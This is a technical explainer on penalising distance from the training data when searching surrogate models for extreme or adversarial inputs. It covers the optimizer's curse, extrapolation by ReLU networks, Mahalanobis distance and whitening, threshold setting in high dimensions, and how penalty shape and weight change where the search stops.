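# Penalising distance from the training data when searching a learned model for extreme or adversarial inputs

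## Why does a search for extreme outputs leave the training data?

A learned model is a function, such as a neural network, fitted to examples so that it predicts an output from an input vector (a list of numbers). The examples come from a true function, the real relation between input and output, which might be a physics simulation, a laboratory measurement or a wine critic's verdict. Engineers often use a learned model as a surrogate, in place of the true function, because the true function is slow. *WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that simulating the airflow over one candidate aircraft wing takes about 30 processor-core hours on average, while a neural network estimates the same quantities in about a second.

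Because a surrogate model is quick to evaluate, it can be used to search for inputs with extreme predicted outputs, such as the wing with the highest ratio of lift to drag or the engine settings with the lowest emissions. This is called an extremal search. An adversarial search looks for inputs that make the model err or behave badly. Both often end at inputs unlike anything in the training data, where the model's output is unreliable. A common guard is a distance penalty, which worsens an input's score as it moves away from the training data.

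### How the search works

Training adjusts the model's parameters, written $\phi$, to reduce its average squared error on $N$ examples:

$$\phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\hat f_\phi(x_i) - y_i\big)^2$$

Here $x_i$ is a training input, $y_i$ its recorded output and $\hat f_\phi$ the model. The training distribution is the distribution that produced the $x_i$.

The search then freezes $\phi$ and changes the input. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, a review of searches that must rely on a fixed dataset, give the usual procedure, gradient ascent:

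$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\nabla_x \hat f_{\phi^*}(x_t)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x \hat f$ gives how steeply the prediction rises with each coordinate of the input, and $\eta$ sets the step size. Each step moves the input slightly toward a higher prediction. No term in this update refers to the training inputs, although they shaped $\hat f$ and may supply the starting point. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021), for example, starts from the training input with the best recorded output. Starting inside the data keeps the first few steps close to it but does not limit how far later steps can go.

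Adversarial searches often have a built-in limit on how far they move from real examples. *Modeling Design and Control Problems Involving Neural Network Surrogates* (Yang, Balaprakash and Leyffer, 2021) writes out the standard version for image classifiers as an optimisation problem, in which the search looks for the image closest to a given photograph among those the classifier puts in a different, chosen class. An extremal search has no such distance term unless someone adds one, and the same is true of an adversarial search that looks for any failure anywhere.

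Model errors are unwanted in an extremal search, which is meant to find the extreme of the true function, but they are the goal of an adversarial search. Even in an adversarial search, an error on an input that could never occur is of little use.

### Selecting the highest prediction selects an overestimate

Even if a model's errors average zero, the candidate with the highest prediction will on average turn out worse than predicted, because picking the highest prediction favours candidates that the model overestimates. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed this and named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

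*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) proves that if estimates are unbiased, the average overestimate of the highest-rated option is zero or more. Let *a* be the option with the highest estimate and *b* the option that is truly best. The estimate for *a* is at least as high as the estimate for *b*, and the true value of *a* is at most the true value of *b*, so *a* is overestimated by at least as much as *b*. The identity of *b* does not depend on the estimates, so its overestimate averages zero, and the average for *a* must be at least that.

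The overestimate grows with the number of options and shrinks as their true values move further apart. Ben-Haim reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures for options with identical true values and independent, normally distributed estimates. On average, the highest of three estimates exceeds that option's true value by 0.85 standard deviations of the estimates, and the highest of ten by 1.54. When the true values of three options lie one standard deviation apart, the average overestimate falls from 0.85 to 0.22.

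A search through a surrogate considers far more than ten options. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, prove that if errors average zero and have tails no heavier than a normal distribution of scale $\sigma$, then the expected overestimate for the top pick among $N$ candidates is at most $2\sigma\sqrt{\ln N}$, and that in some cases the overestimate grows at this rate. For a million candidates, their bounds put the worst-case expected overestimate between about $3\sigma$ and $7.4\sigma$. They also prove that a model can have any $R^2$ short of perfect, however high, and still pick the worst candidate available ($R^2$ is the share of the variation in the true outputs that the model accounts for).

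The search leaves the training data because the model's errors are uneven. The optimizer's curse alone doesn't explain this, since it also applies to a fixed set of familiar options. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) describes a simulated refugee-matching problem in which, by construction, no way of assigning refugees to cities could raise expected employment above random assignment. Optimising against a fitted model, and then scoring the result with a model, still produced reported gains of around 60%. The paper identifies regularisation, the deliberate smoothing that keeps a model from memorising noise, as one source of these false gains. Regularisation causes biases that are small on the historical data but can become large on the different mix of cases that an optimised policy creates. A test set held out from the historical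 data will not reveal these biases.

### Training does not fix the model's values elsewhere

The training loss above contains only terms at the $x_i$, so two models that agree at every training input have the same loss, however much they disagree elsewhere. Smoothness usually keeps a model's predictions sensible between examples, but beyond the outermost examples there is no data on the far side to constrain them. Khaireh-Walieh, Langevin and colleagues (2023), in *A newcomer's guide to deep learning for inverse design in nano-photonics*, trained a network to predict how a stack of thin films reflects light. Its predictions were accurate inside the training range, but the average error was around 20% for inputs only 10% larger than the largest training values.

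Together with the optimizer's curse, this explains the drift. The search picks out large overestimates, and the largest lie where there are no training examples, which in many dimensions is most of the space. The wings in WingBench have 38 input variables, and the search may move each of them up to 3.5 standard deviations from its mean. In one of the tested methods, an evolutionary algorithm (which needs no gradients) searched the surrogate and then submitted the 32 designs with the highest predictions to the full airflow simulation. At the lowest of three lift settings, none of these designs returned a valid score in any of ten repetitions, so the simulation confirmed none of the surrogate's high predictions. Yang, Xia and colleagues warn that such failures reflect their meshing and solver set-up and do not prove the wings physically impossible.

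### ReLU networks continue in straight lines

A model's output beyond its training data depends on its architecture, and ReLU networks, which are very common, extrapolate in straight lines. A ReLU unit takes a weighted sum $z$ of its inputs and outputs $\max(0, z)$, which is zero when $z$ is negative and increases linearly when $z$ is positive. A network of these units is piecewise affine, meaning that the input space divides into finitely many regions and the output within each region is $Vx + a$ for a fixed $V$ and $a$.

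Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, worked out what this implies at a distance. Take any input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. The regions are convex and there are only finitely many, so past some value of $\alpha$ the point $\alpha x$ enters a region that it never leaves. From there on the output is

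$$\hat f(\alpha x) = \alpha\,Vx + a$$

and it grows in proportion to $\alpha$, upwards or downwards, unless $Vx$ happens to be zero. In a classifier the gaps between the class scores grow in the same way, which drives the stated probability of one class towards 100%. Hein and colleagues prove this for almost every direction, under a mild condition on the weights.

That result concerns the limit, but Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that ReLU networks became almost linear soon after the training data ended. They trained networks on curved functions and fitted straight lines to the networks' predictions outside the training range, and every fit had an $R^2$ above 0.99. They also prove that, for a very wide two-layer network under idealised training, the slope at distance $t$ from the origin differs from its final value by an amount of order $1/t$.

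For example, suppose the true function is $f(x) = x - x^2/8$ and the training inputs lie between −2 and 2. The best recorded output is 1.5, at $x = 2$, but the true maximum is 2, at $x = 4$, a little way outside the data. Suppose also that the model fits perfectly within the training range and continues beyond $x = 2$ in a straight line with the slope it has there, which is 0.5. At $x = 4$ it predicts 2.5, which is only 0.5 too high. At $x = 10$ it predicts 5.5, while the true value is −2.5. Gradient ascent on the model goes past the true maximum because the model's slope stays at 0.5.

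However, a network's output can grow without bound only if its input can, as Hein and colleagues point out, and image pixels have a fixed range. Linear extrapolation is also sometimes correct. Xu and colleagues found that ReLU networks extrapolated well when the true function was linear and the training inputs covered every direction, but failed on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. Hein and colleagues show that networks built from radial basis functions, whose units respond only near particular training points, assign nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) gets a similar effect in ReLU classifiers by adding a class that dominates the original ones far from the data. These designs remove the false certainty but don't supply the right answer.

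### An engine with negative emissions and an impossible wine

Yang, Balaprakash and Leyffer looked for the lowest-emission way to drive a given 25-minute trip. Their network, trained on second-by-second data from 64 trips, predicted nitrogen oxide, carbon monoxide and torque from fuel injection, engine speed and compression ratio. An optimiser chose settings for each second to minimise a weighted sum of the two pollutants while still delivering the torque that the trip required. Each input was limited to its range in the training data, but the optimiser chose combinations of fuel injection and engine speed that occurred nowhere in the data, and the predicted emissions were negative.

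To fix this, they confined the inputs to the convex hull of the training data, meaning all the weighted averages of training inputs. The solutions then looked like real driving. The drawback, as they note, is that the true minimum may lie outside the hull. They were also somewhat lucky that the error was easy to spot, since emissions can't be negative. If the network had predicted a small positive number in the same region, where there was no training data, nobody could have told from the output alone that it was wrong.

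Shi, Emadikhiav and colleagues (2022), in *Constraint Learning to Define Trust Regions in Predictive-Model Embedded Optimization*, give an example of an optimiser choosing an implausible input. A neural network predicts critics' scores from the measured chemistry of a wine, and the optimiser looks for the chemistry with the highest predicted score. It returned a wine with high acidity and high pH, even though a high pH means low acidity and the two move in opposite directions in the data. Shi and colleagues object both that nobody can use such a recipe and that, even if someone could make the wine, there would be no reason to trust its predicted score.

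In both cases, limiting each variable separately was not enough to keep the search near the training data. The fuel rate and engine speed were each ordinary, but the data contained no precedent for their combination. Any measure of distance from the data must therefore account for combinations of variables.

### Extremal Goodhart

Both halves of the explanation above are instances of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) splits the law into several mechanisms, two of which apply here, with the model's output as the proxy and the true function as the goal. In *regressional* Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for high noise, which is the optimizer's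 curse. In *extremal* Goodhart, selection pushes into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways for extremal Goodhart to happen. The model may be too simple, so that an error that was negligible in the observed region becomes large outside it, as when a straight line is used to continue a curve. Or the system being modelled may behave differently at extremes. For example, a wind gauge pushed past its design limit may read systematically low, so a relation between measured wind and damage that held in ordinary weather fails in a storm. Staying near the data can prevent extremal Goodhart. It can also reduce regressional Goodhart to the extent that errors are smaller near the data, but it cannot eliminate it, since Manheim and Garrabrant call it unavoidable for any inexact measure.

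### Three things that are easy to confuse

An *out-of-distribution input* is one that the training distribution would very rarely or never produce, regardless of what the model outputs there. An *output outside the range seen in training* is a prediction above or below every recorded value. A *false output* is one far from what the true function gives at that input, so it can only be identified by evaluating the true function there.

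An output can be correct even when it or its input lies outside the training data. Xu and colleagues' linear functions gave correct outputs for out-of-distribution inputs. The best wing in WingBench scored 34.0 in the full simulation, while the highest value in the source data was 29.4. The two figures are not quite the same measure (one averages three flight speeds, the other is for a single condition), but the purpose of an extremal search is to find verified results beyond the recorded range. A rule that rejected every output outside that range would have caught the negative emissions but also rejected the wing. An output can also be false at an ordinary input, because the optimizer's curse applies within the training data too. The wine is an input that cannot exist, so it has no true output to compare with the prediction. The term "unrealistic prediction" covers both this case and false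 outputs.

A distance penalty acts on the input alone. It subtracts from the search objective an amount that grows once the input lies more than a threshold $k$ from the data:

$$\max_x \;\; \hat f(x) - \lambda\,\max\big(0,\; d(x) - k\big)$$

Here $d(x)$ is the distance of $x$ from the data, in standard deviations under some chosen definition, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty increases per unit of distance. Khaireh-Walieh and colleagues recommend this kind of penalty when the limits of the design variables are known, and say its main drawback is that the weight must be tuned for each problem. In one WingBench run, an AI agent added such a term unprompted after finding that the surrogate's predictions were too optimistic. The simulated lift-to-drag ratio of its best wing then rose from 33.15 to 33.40 before levelling off. This gain is small, and there was no run without the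 penalty to compare it with.

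## What does "k standard deviations from the data" mean for a vector?

If a measurement averages 10 in the training data with a standard deviation of 2, a value of 16 is three standard deviations from the data. For a vector, a distance penalty has to combine the deviations of all the coordinates into one number. The two usual ways to do this can disagree by a factor of more than four even with two coordinates. In a hundred dimensions, a threshold of 3 excludes practically all of the training data, although it would include most of it for a single number.

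### Z-scores and Mahalanobis distance

The z-score of coordinate $i$ is

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of that coordinate over the training inputs. A search can limit each z-score separately, say to between −3 and 3. This gives a box-shaped trust region, the trust region being the set of inputs within which the search may rely on the model. The input limits that failed in the emissions example formed such a box.

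The Mahalanobis distance, which the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis introduced in 1936, takes correlations into account:

$$d_M(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the vector of means and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which contains the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair of coordinates.

Take two variables with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation 0.9, so that they usually rise and fall together. The formula becomes

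$$d_M^2 = \frac{x_1^2 - 1.8\,x_1x_2 + x_2^2}{0.19}$$

At the point (2, 2), the squared distance is 0.8/0.19, or 4.2, so the distance is 2.05. At (2, −2), the squared distance is 15.2/0.19, or 80, so the distance is 8.94. The two points have z-scores of the same size. If the data are normally distributed, about 12% of them lie further out than the first point, and about one in 2 × 10¹⁷ lies further out than the second.

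The Mahalanobis distance is also the largest number of standard deviations by which any weighted sum of $x$'s coordinates differs from its mean over the data. At (2, −2), the sum that gives this maximum is $x_1 - x_2$. It equals 4 and has a standard deviation of 0.447 over the data, so the distance is 4/0.447 = 8.94. Each coordinate is itself a weighted sum, so the Mahalanobis distance is never smaller than the largest z-score.

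Ashraf, Keshavarzzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Informed Operation Excellence of Gas Turbine System with Machine Learning*, trained networks on plant records from a 395-megawatt gas turbine and searched for the most efficient way to generate 390 megawatts. With a separate limit on each variable, the optimiser chose a fuel flow of 28.56 pounds per second, the lowest in the records, even though the power output was close to the highest. The predicted efficiency was 47.8%, against a recorded maximum of about 43%. It was also inconsistent with the predicted heat rate (the heat used per kilowatt-hour), which implied an efficiency of 53%. When Ashraf and colleagues added a limit on the Mahalanobis distance, the optimiser chose 47.4 pounds per second. The predicted efficiency was then 43.0%, within half a percentage point of the efficiency implied by the heat rate.

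### Whitening

Whitening is a change of coordinates that turns Mahalanobis distance into ordinary distance. It replaces $x$ with $u = W(x-\mu)$, where the matrix $W$ makes the new coordinates uncorrelated and gives each variance 1. *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation* (Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer, 2015) gives the condition that $W$ must satisfy, $W^\top W = \Sigma^{-1}$. The squared length of $u$ is then $(x-\mu)^\top W^\top W (x-\mu)$, which is the squared Mahalanobis distance. Converting each original coordinate to a z-score also equalises the variances, but it does not remove the correlations.

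In the two-variable example, one valid $W$ takes the sum and the difference of the variables and divides each by its standard deviation. The point (2, 2) becomes (2.05, 0) and the point (2, −2) becomes (0, 8.94).

Infinitely many choices of $W$ are valid, because whitened data stay white under any rotation. A penalty on the length of $u$ is the same for all of them, since rotation preserves length. But the choice matters for separate limits on each whitened coordinate, because it determines the orientation of the resulting box.

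### What many dimensions do

Suppose the $d$ whitened coordinates are independent and normally distributed. Each squared coordinate averages 1, so the squared distance from the mean averages $d$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d}$. In 100 dimensions, the squared distance averages 100 with a standard deviation of about 14, so typical data lie about 10 from the mean, give or take 0.7. As $d$ grows, the typical distance grows as $\sqrt{d}$ while the spread stays near 0.7, so the data lie in a shell that is thin compared with its radius.

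In high dimensions, samples from a standard normal distribution rarely fall near the mean, even though the density is highest there. *Lecture notes on high-dimensional data* (2021) acknowledges that this seems surprising. It happens because there is very little volume near the mean. The density falls with distance $r$ from the mean as $e^{-r^2/2}$, but the volume at that distance grows as $r^{d-1}$. Their product peaks at $r = \sqrt{d-1}$, which is 9.95 in 100 dimensions.

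The table gives the consequences for independent normal coordinates. Each coordinate stays within three standard deviations with probability 0.9973, so all $d$ do with probability $0.9973^d$.

| Coordinates ($d$) | Typical distance ($\sqrt{d}$) | Share of data within distance 3 | Share with every z-score within 3 | Distance that holds 99% of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 99.7% | 99.7% | 2.6 |
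| 2 | 1.4 | 98.9% | 99.5% | 3.0 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 47% | 97% | 4.8 |
| 100 | 10.0 | about 2 × 10⁻³⁴ | 76% | 11.7 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | practically none | 7% | 33.3 |

Much of this holds even if the data are not normally distributed. The squared Mahalanobis distance averages $d$ over any data set, provided that $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of that data set. A thin shell requires a further condition. *Thin-shell bounds via parallel coupling* (2025) proves that for every whitened log-concave distribution, the spread of the length stays below a fixed constant however large $d$ becomes. Log-concave distributions have a single peak and tails no heavier than exponential. They include the normal distribution and the uniform distribution on a cube.

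### The radius dilemma

In 100 dimensions, a distance penalty that keeps the search within 3 standard deviations of the mean excludes all typical training inputs. Raising the threshold to 11.7 includes 99% of the data, but it also allows a point that is 11.7 standard deviations from the mean in one direction and at the mean in all the others. The probability that a normal variable falls ten or more standard deviations from its mean is about 10⁻²³.

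It might seem that such a point is no stranger than the data. Every typical training input in 100 dimensions is also about ten standard deviations out in some weighted sum of its coordinates. The difference is that each training input has its own such direction, whereas the search picks the direction that raises the prediction. Suppose that the model is linear in the whitened coordinates, as ReLU networks nearly are soon after the data end:

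$$\hat f = w^\top u + c$$

Over the training data, this prediction has standard deviation $\lVert w \rVert$. The best point within distance $k$ of the mean is $u = k\,w/\lVert w \rVert$, and its prediction is $k\lVert w \rVert$, or $k$ standard deviations, above average. So with a threshold of 11.7, the search returns a prediction 11.7 standard deviations above average, while the highest prediction among a million training inputs would be about 4.9 standard deviations above average.

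A box has the opposite weakness, because it is tight along each axis but its corners are far from the mean. Limiting each whitened coordinate to ±3.9 holds 99% of the data in 100 dimensions, and ±4.4 does so in 1,000. In 100 dimensions, however, the corners lie 39 from the mean, and a search on a linear model with equal weights ends at one of them. The wing search had 38 inputs that could each move 3.5 standard deviations, so its corners were at a distance of 21.6, whereas typical designs would lie at about 6.2 if the inputs were independent.

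A vector can satisfy limits on both its length and its individual coordinates and still be extreme in another direction. If all 100 whitened coordinates equal 1.17, the vector has length 11.7 and no coordinate is unusual, but the sum of the coordinates is 11.7 standard deviations from its mean.

A partial fix is to measure the penalty's distance from a typical training input instead of the mean. A threshold of 3 then makes sense again. The search starts in the shell, can move at most three standard deviations in the direction that most improves its objective, and usually ends about 10.4 standard deviations from the mean, where plenty of data lie. However, each search covers only the neighbourhood of one example, so covering the whole data set takes many starting points.

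### The empty centre

A hinge penalty on distance from the mean is zero everywhere inside the threshold, including near the centre, where there is almost no data. This is harmless for many surrogates, since an input with average values of everything is often ordinary. It matters more for a generative model that turns random noise into images or video. Such a model is trained only on noise vectors with lengths close to $\sqrt{d}$, and vectors near the centre are much shorter.

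Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026), in *StressDream*, run an adversarial search over noise vectors of this kind. Their models predict what the cameras of a car or robot will record, and the search looks for noise that produces a collision or a failed task. The driving model takes 921,600 noise coordinates, so its shell has a radius of 960. Seo and colleagues point out that the zero vector has high density but would almost never occur as a sample. They therefore penalise departures from the shell in either direction, subtracting a multiple of

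$$\left(\lVert \epsilon \rVert - \sqrt{d}\right)^2$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise vector. Because a vector of the right length can still contain patterns that random noise would not, they add two more terms. One shuffles the coordinates into blocks and penalises correlations within them, and the other penalises uneven power across spatial frequencies.

Seo and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car whose steering reversed at random, where they could work out which action sequences could end in failure. When they removed the three terms, the search also produced failures for many sequences that could not fail. Because they removed the terms together, the result doesn't isolate the effect of the length term.

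*Saving Foundation Flow-Matching Priors for Inverse Problems* (2025) uses a hard limit instead. It leaves a noise vector unchanged if its length is within a set percentage of $\sqrt{d}$, and otherwise rescales the vector to the nearer end of that range.

The radius $\sqrt{d}$ is only right if the coordinates have variance 1. Průšek, Novozámský and Šroubek (2026), in *Match the Geometry Before the Surrogate*, checked this for a network that encodes molecules as vectors of 256 numbers. The model's training assumes that these vectors follow a standard normal distribution, which would give them a length of about 16. The measured lengths for 249,455 molecules averaged 7.98, with a standard deviation of 0.71, so a threshold of 16 would have been twice the radius of the actual shell. The variation was also concentrated in few directions, equivalent to about 65 equally variable ones. *Aligning Latent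 Geometry for Spherical Flow Matching in Image Generation* (2026) reports average lengths between 0.35 and 0.95 of $\sqrt{d}$ for three image encoders. Whitening with the data's own covariance corrects the scale, but anyone who skips it needs to measure the lengths.

How much a search gains from staying on the shell is less certain. Moss, Ober and Diethe (2025), in *Return of the Latent Space COWBOYS*, argue that the usual practice of searching a box around the centre can't target the useful region. In a 128-dimensional molecule encoder, 95% of 5,000 sampled training molecules fell within a shell 0.06 thick. Průšek and colleagues tested the idea with 30 evaluations per search. Candidates from the shell beat candidates from a box on 9 of 11 tasks when the optimiser chose the best of 2,048 random candidates, but the shell gave no advantage when the optimiser used gradient steps to find the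 best candidate. Controlling a vector's length may also matter less than controlling its direction, since *Aligning Latent Geometry* found that the image decoder (the network that turns the vector back into an image) was much more sensitive to direction.

### Setting the threshold

For normally distributed data, the squared Mahalanobis distance follows the chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of a sum of $d$ squared independent standard normal variables. To set the threshold, choose the share of the data that it should admit, look up the matching value of chi-squared, and take the square root:

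$$k = \sqrt{\chi^2_{d,\,0.99}}$$

In 100 dimensions the 99% value is 135.8, so $k$ is about 11.7. Shi and colleagues used the 95% value in their comparison of trust regions, which gives a $k$ of 2.4 for two inputs and 3.9 for eight. They advise tuning $k$ when the data are not normally distributed.

The threshold can also be set from the data. *Two-Stage Residual Learning for Modelling Strength-Informed Optimisation of Thermal Systems* (Ansar, Ashraf and colleagues, 2026) does this for a gas turbine with eight input variables. It computes the Mahalanobis distance of every reference record and uses the 95th percentile as a hard limit while searching for the highest predicted efficiency. This assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, but it excludes one real record in twenty, and those outlying records may be among the most interesting in an extremal search.

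In the earlier turbine study, Ashraf and colleagues set the limit to 0.9 and described it as a number of standard deviations. With nine inputs, typical records lie at a Mahalanobis distance of about 3 from the mean, and if the data were normal, only about one record in 4,000 would lie within 0.9. The fuel flow in their solution is 1.5 standard deviations above the recorded mean, so the solution's Mahalanobis distance must be at least 1.5. The 0.9 must therefore be on some other scale, and without knowing that scale there is no basis for using it on another problem.

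### Estimating the covariance

The formulas above assume that $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are known. In practice they come from $N$ training inputs, and with few inputs the estimate of $\Sigma$ is poor in exactly the directions that matter most to its inverse. Sampling error makes some directions look less variable than they are, and dividing by a variance that is too small makes distances too large. For normal data, the squared distance of a new input from the same distribution is too large on average by a factor of about

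$$\frac{N-1}{N-d-2}$$

With 100 coordinates and 200 training inputs, this factor is 2.0. New inputs then typically appear to be at a distance of about 14 from the mean instead of 10, so a threshold of 11.7 would penalise most of them. The training inputs don't reveal the problem, because their squared distances still average almost exactly 100. Setting the threshold on inputs that weren't used to estimate $\Sigma$ avoids this error.

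If $N$ is no larger than $d$, the estimated covariance is singular, so some directions have zero variance and $\Sigma^{-1}$ does not exist. This can also happen with plenty of data. For example, the second system that Ansar and colleagues study is an oil refinery, with 817 simulated operating points. Its inputs include the flows of four crude oils, and the simulations hold the total flow constant, so the total has no variance apart from rounding.

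Ansar and colleagues handle singular matrices with the pseudoinverse $\Sigma^+$, which inverts the non-zero variances and leaves the zeros as zeros. Movement in a zero-variance direction therefore adds nothing to the distance. If the total crude flow has exactly zero variance, raising all four flows by the same amount leaves the distance unchanged, even though every training input has the same total. Their refinery search prevents this with a separate constraint that keeps the total between 80 and 82 kilograms per second. When the zeros come from a shortage of data, there may be no such constraint to add. With 50 training inputs in 100 dimensions, the distance doesn't penalise movement in at least 51 directions, even though the training data has no variation in them.

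Regularising the covariance is usually safer. The simplest method adds a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the variance along every principal axis (the uncorrelated directions of the data) before inverting. *Isotropy Matters* (2024) does this when whitening the vectors that a code-search system compares. In a distance penalty, it gives every direction a standard deviation of at least $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so movement in an unobserved direction incurs a finite penalty instead of none. It also reduces the distance assigned to unusual combinations of values. In the two-variable example, the variances along the two axes are 1.9 and 0.1. Adding 0.1 to each lowers the distance of (2, −2) from 8.94 to 6.32 and barely changes that of (2, 2), from 2.05 to 2.00.

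Shrinkage is a related method that blends the estimated covariance with a simpler matrix, often one that keeps the variances and sets all correlations to zero. Replacing the estimate entirely with that matrix makes the distance the square root of the sum of squared z-scores, so both points in the example would have a distance of 2.83.

Heavy tails also make a limit set in standard deviations unreliable. Suppose 99 readings have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and one faulty reading is 50. The standard deviation of all 100 is about 5, so a limit of three standard deviations reaches beyond 15. The median and the median absolute deviation (the median distance from the median) barely change because of one bad value, and there are similarly robust estimates of covariance matrices. If the extreme values are genuine, removing their influence would be a mistake, but the chi-squared threshold is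 still wrong. Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, a common model of heavy-tailed data, puts 1.2% of values beyond three standard deviations, compared with 0.27% for the normal distribution.

### Clustered data

Even perfect estimates of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ describe the data as a single ellipsoid, which some data do not fit. Suppose a machine runs equally often in two modes, and one input clusters around −5 in one mode and around 5 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. The overall mean is 0 and the overall standard deviation is 5.1. A penalty on distance from the mean is lowest at 0, even though 0 is five within-cluster standard deviations from the centre of either cluster. The penalty is higher for the real data, which lie about one overall standard deviation from the mean.

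The density is low in the gap between two clusters. At the centre of a high-dimensional shell, the density is highest at the mean, and samples are rare only because the region is so small. Whitening does not remove the gap, because it rescales the clusters and the gap together.

If the clusters are known, the natural remedy is to give each its own mean $\mu_j$ and covariance $\Sigma_j$ and to use the distance to the nearest one:

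$$d(x) = \min_j \sqrt{(x-\mu_j)^\top \Sigma_j^{-1}(x-\mu_j)}$$

The value 0 then lies at distance 5, and a threshold of 3 excludes it. Each cluster needs enough data to estimate its own covariance, which makes the sampling problem harder. Measuring distance to individual training examples avoids having to identify clusters, while a convex hull would include the gap between clusters.

For each of their test functions, Shi and colleagues generated inputs centred on the true minimum and then removed those in a central region. Distance from the mean is smallest in the middle of this hole, where the model has no examples. The true minimum also lies there, so in this test a penalty on distance from the mean happens to pull the search toward the right answer. With real data, the best input may not lie near the average one.

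## How do the shape and weight of the penalty change where the search stops?

Even after the distance and threshold are chosen, where a penalised search stops depends on the shape of the penalty and its weight $\lambda$. On the same model, the search can stop 0.3, 3 or 9 standard deviations from the mean, or never stop.

### Where each penalty stops

Suppose the model's output rises by $a$ for every standard deviation $r$ that the input moves away from the mean, roughly as a ReLU network's output does once the data end. The search then maximises

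$$a\,r - P(r)$$

where $P$ is the penalty. It moves outward while $a$ exceeds the penalty's slope $P'(r)$ and stops where the slope catches up.

The quadratic penalty $\lambda r^2$ has slope $2\lambda r$, so the search stops at $r = a/(2\lambda)$, where that slope equals $a$. The linear hinge $\lambda\max(0, r-k)$ is flat up to the threshold $k$ and has slope $\lambda$ beyond it. If $\lambda$ is greater than $a$, the search stops at $k$. If $\lambda$ is smaller, every further step raises the penalised score and the search never stops.

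The squared hinge $\lambda\max(0, r-k)^2$ has slope $2\lambda(r-k)$ beyond the threshold, so the search stops at $k + a/(2\lambda)$. The slope of a hinge on the squared distance, $\lambda\max(0, r^2-k^2)$, jumps from 0 to $2\lambda k$ at the threshold and then keeps growing, so the search stops at $k$ or $a/(2\lambda)$, whichever is larger. A hard bound forbids any $r$ above $k$.

The table gives the stopping points for a slope of $a = 6$ and a threshold of $k = 3$.

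| Penalty | Stopping point | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 2$ | $\lambda = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | $a/(2\lambda)$ | 6 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Linear hinge | $k$ if $\lambda > a$, never if $\lambda < a$ | never | never | 3 |
| Squared hinge | $k + a/(2\lambda)$ | 9 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Hinge on squared distance | larger of $k$ and $a/(2\lambda)$ | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Hard bound | $k$ | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The quadratic penalty has no threshold, so it pulls the search toward the mean even inside the data. At $\lambda = 10$ the search returns an input 0.3 standard deviations from the mean. About three quarters of normally distributed data lie further out than that, so the result is useless as an extreme. Setting $\lambda = 1$ would stop the search at exactly 3 standard deviations, but only for a model with this slope. On a model twice as steep, the same weight would stop it at 6.

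The squared hinge is zero up to the threshold distance from the data, but the search always stops beyond that threshold. Doubling the weight halves the overshoot, though no finite weight removes it. The overshoot is also proportional to $a$, so it is largest where the prediction rises fastest, and overestimates are most likely there.

The linear hinge either keeps the search within the threshold or fails to stop it, and the user needs to know $a$ to tell which. For a ReLU network, a large enough weight always exists, because a network with finitely many linear pieces has a steepest slope $L$. If an input at distance $r > k$ is moved straight toward the mean until its distance is $k$, the prediction falls by at most $L(r-k)$ and the penalty falls by $\lambda(r-k)$, so the score improves if $\lambda > L$. The best-scoring input must then lie within the threshold. However, $L$ is hard to compute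 for a large network, and it may be far steeper than any slope the search encounters.

### Exact penalties have a kink

A penalty is exact if some finite weight gives the same optimum as the hard bound. The linear hinge is the standard example, and *Hinge-Proximal Stochastic Gradient Methods for Convex Optimization with Functional Constraints* (2025) builds its algorithms on this property. *A Unifying Theory of Exactness of Linear Penalty Functions* (2018) shows that, in general, a penalty that is smooth at the solution cannot be exact. A smooth penalty has zero slope at the edge of the trust region, so it cannot offset the model's slope $a$ there. For the same reason, *Penalty methods to compute stationary solutions in constrained optimization problems* (2022) notes that solutions under the squared penalty often stay outside the limit at every finite weight. The hinge on squared distance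 can be exact because it still has a kink at $k$, despite the square.

Rounding off the kink brings back a small error. A common choice is the softplus function, which replaces the linear hinge by

$$\frac{\lambda}{\kappa}\ln\!\left(1 + e^{\kappa(r-k)}\right)$$

where a larger $\kappa$ gives a sharper bend. With $\lambda = 10$ and $\kappa = 10$, the search in the example stops at 3.04. With $\lambda = 20$ it stops at 2.92, since softplus starts to rise before the threshold. *Adding Heavy-Ball Momentum to Distributed Constrained Optimization for Energy Resource Management* (2026) proves the general version for limits on individual variables: the hinge gives the constrained optimum above a certain weight, while a softplus penalty with fixed settings generally gives only an approximation.

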